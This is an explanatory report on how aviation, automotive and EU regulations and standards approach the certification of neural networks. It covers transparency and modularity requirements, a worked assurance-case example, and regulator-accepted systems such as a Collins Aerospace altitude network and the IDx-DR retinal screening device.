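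In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) states that AI tools may not need their own approval if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. A language model that writes proofs for a trusted proof checker seems to meet this condition, but one that writes test reports engineers accept without checking would not.

The aviation industry is writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes a first issue limited to Level C and below and to networks that don't learn in service. The draft groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers assess as a single entity. This is modularity only at the boundary, because the standard doesn't require engineers to divide the network itself.

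The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft in late October, with a target of 31 December. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worries that the standard concentrates on how developers build a network, with too little on the finished product. The FAA would prefer measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to input changes.

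### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, grades requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. NASA's software handbook lists the coverage test described above under ASIL D, so neural networks cause the same difficulty in cars as in aircraft.

ISO 26262 favours modular design more explicitly than DO-178C. It recommends software components of limited size and complexity, with small interfaces. It also defines freedom from interference as the absence of failures that spread from one part to another and break a safety requirement, such as the overwritten memory and missed deadlines described earlier. If engineers can rule out such failures, an entertainment program can share a computer with the brake software without meeting the same standard. They can also divide an ASIL D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts that each meet ASIL B. But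 a wrong distance that a network sends on time and in the right format doesn't count as interference, so isolating the network doesn't show whether its output is right.

Two newer documents address that question. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts the existing car standards to AI and covers data, training and monitoring in service. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires developers of autonomous vehicles to make a complete argument that the vehicle is safe. It doesn't prescribe a design, so a company could use it for a single end-to-end network but would still have to justify every claim about that network. Both documents are voluntary in the United States, where no federal regulator approves a car's software before sale.

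### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI across industries and imposes most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement concerns the output, so an opaque network with good instructions and clearly stated limits might comply. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, but not a proof of either. It allows developers to achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", including backups.

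These duties apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly. The Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes rules for those industries, which is why EASA is drafting its own rules. The duties apply directly to many medical devices.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties were originally due to apply to listed uses, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026, and to safety components of products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

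### What the rules require and reward

| Rule | Transparent design | Modular design |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, Level A | Required in effect, because code must trace to requirements | Rewarded, because isolated parts can have lower levels |
| EASA's guidance | Explanations required, but other safeguards can make up for gaps | Functions must be divided among parts, with no automatic reduction for the learned part |
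| FAA's approach | People must be able to understand or oversee decisions | No automatic reduction for the learned part |
| ISO 26262 | Simple code recommended | Recommended, and rewarded when parts are independent |
| UL 4600 | Neutral, if the safety argument is sound | Neutral, if the safety argument is sound |
| EU AI Act | Users must be able to interpret outputs | Neutral, with redundancy as an option |

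EASA's clearest demand for modularity is its objective of "functional decomposition and allocation down to the lowest level", which Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) quote in full in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. This objective applies to the system's functions. For the network itself, developers only have to describe the architecture they chose. None of these rules requires a network whose internal parts engineers can verify separately.

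### How an assurance case combines the evidence

UL 4600 requires a complete argument in the form of an assurance case, which must state the reasoning that connects each claim to its evidence. DO-178C leaves most of that reasoning unstated, and when Holloway and Graydon reconstructed it, they found the links between evidence and conclusions difficult to discern. This is a problem for neural networks because they can reach full code coverage even when the reason for measuring coverage no longer applies. A written argument gives a reviewer the chance to object to such a result, which would pass a checklist.

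Suppose a car drives itself only in daylight on dry roads, and a neural network measures the distance to obstacles. Its engineers might argue as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the measured distance is within 5 metres of the truth, the car stops in time | A proof about the safety monitor and the brakes |
| In daylight on dry roads, the error exceeds 5 metres in at most 1 encounter in 1,000 | 3,000 independent test encounters without a larger error |
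| At most 1 encounter in 10,000 happens in other conditions without the car noticing | 30,000 trials of the light and rain sensors without a miss, and records from cars in service |

The car can hit an obstacle only if the error is too large or the conditions have changed unnoticed. The chance of a collision is therefore at most 0.001 + 0.0001, or 11 in 10,000 encounters. Each test result has 95% confidence, so the engineers can claim both with at least 90% confidence.

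Writing out the case shows where more work would help and what would overturn the conclusion. Ten times as many clean tests of the network would cut the figure to 2 in 10,000, while a better proof would not change it. If cars in service report large errors more often than the second claim allows, the engineers have to withdraw the conclusion, even though the proof is still correct.

Such a safety case is hard to maintain for a product built on a language model. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the supplier may make updates to the model that the product's owner cannot control. The tests in the case would then have been run on a model the product no longer uses.

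### Networks that regulators have accepted

The best-documented example in aviation is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. The company deliberately chose a Level D function, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company gave the FAA test results and described the network, its operating conditions, the data and the training. The FAA then approved a document explaining how such evidence can satisfy its rules. This approval covers the method of compliance and falls short of approving a product.

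The FAA did not ask for a readable network. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a Collins representative says the company verifies each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, "not by its implementation choice". Behaviour is easier to verify for cruising altitudes than for photographs, because engineers can calculate the expected altitude with the conventional algorithm.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview describes the agency's guidance and research but names no approved system.

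In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and decides, without a doctor reading the image, whether to refer the patient to a specialist. Its design is partly modular. Separate neural-network detectors look for signs that doctors recognise, such as small haemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their results. The main evidence was a trial of the whole system with 900 patients, in which it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The targets, fixed in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.
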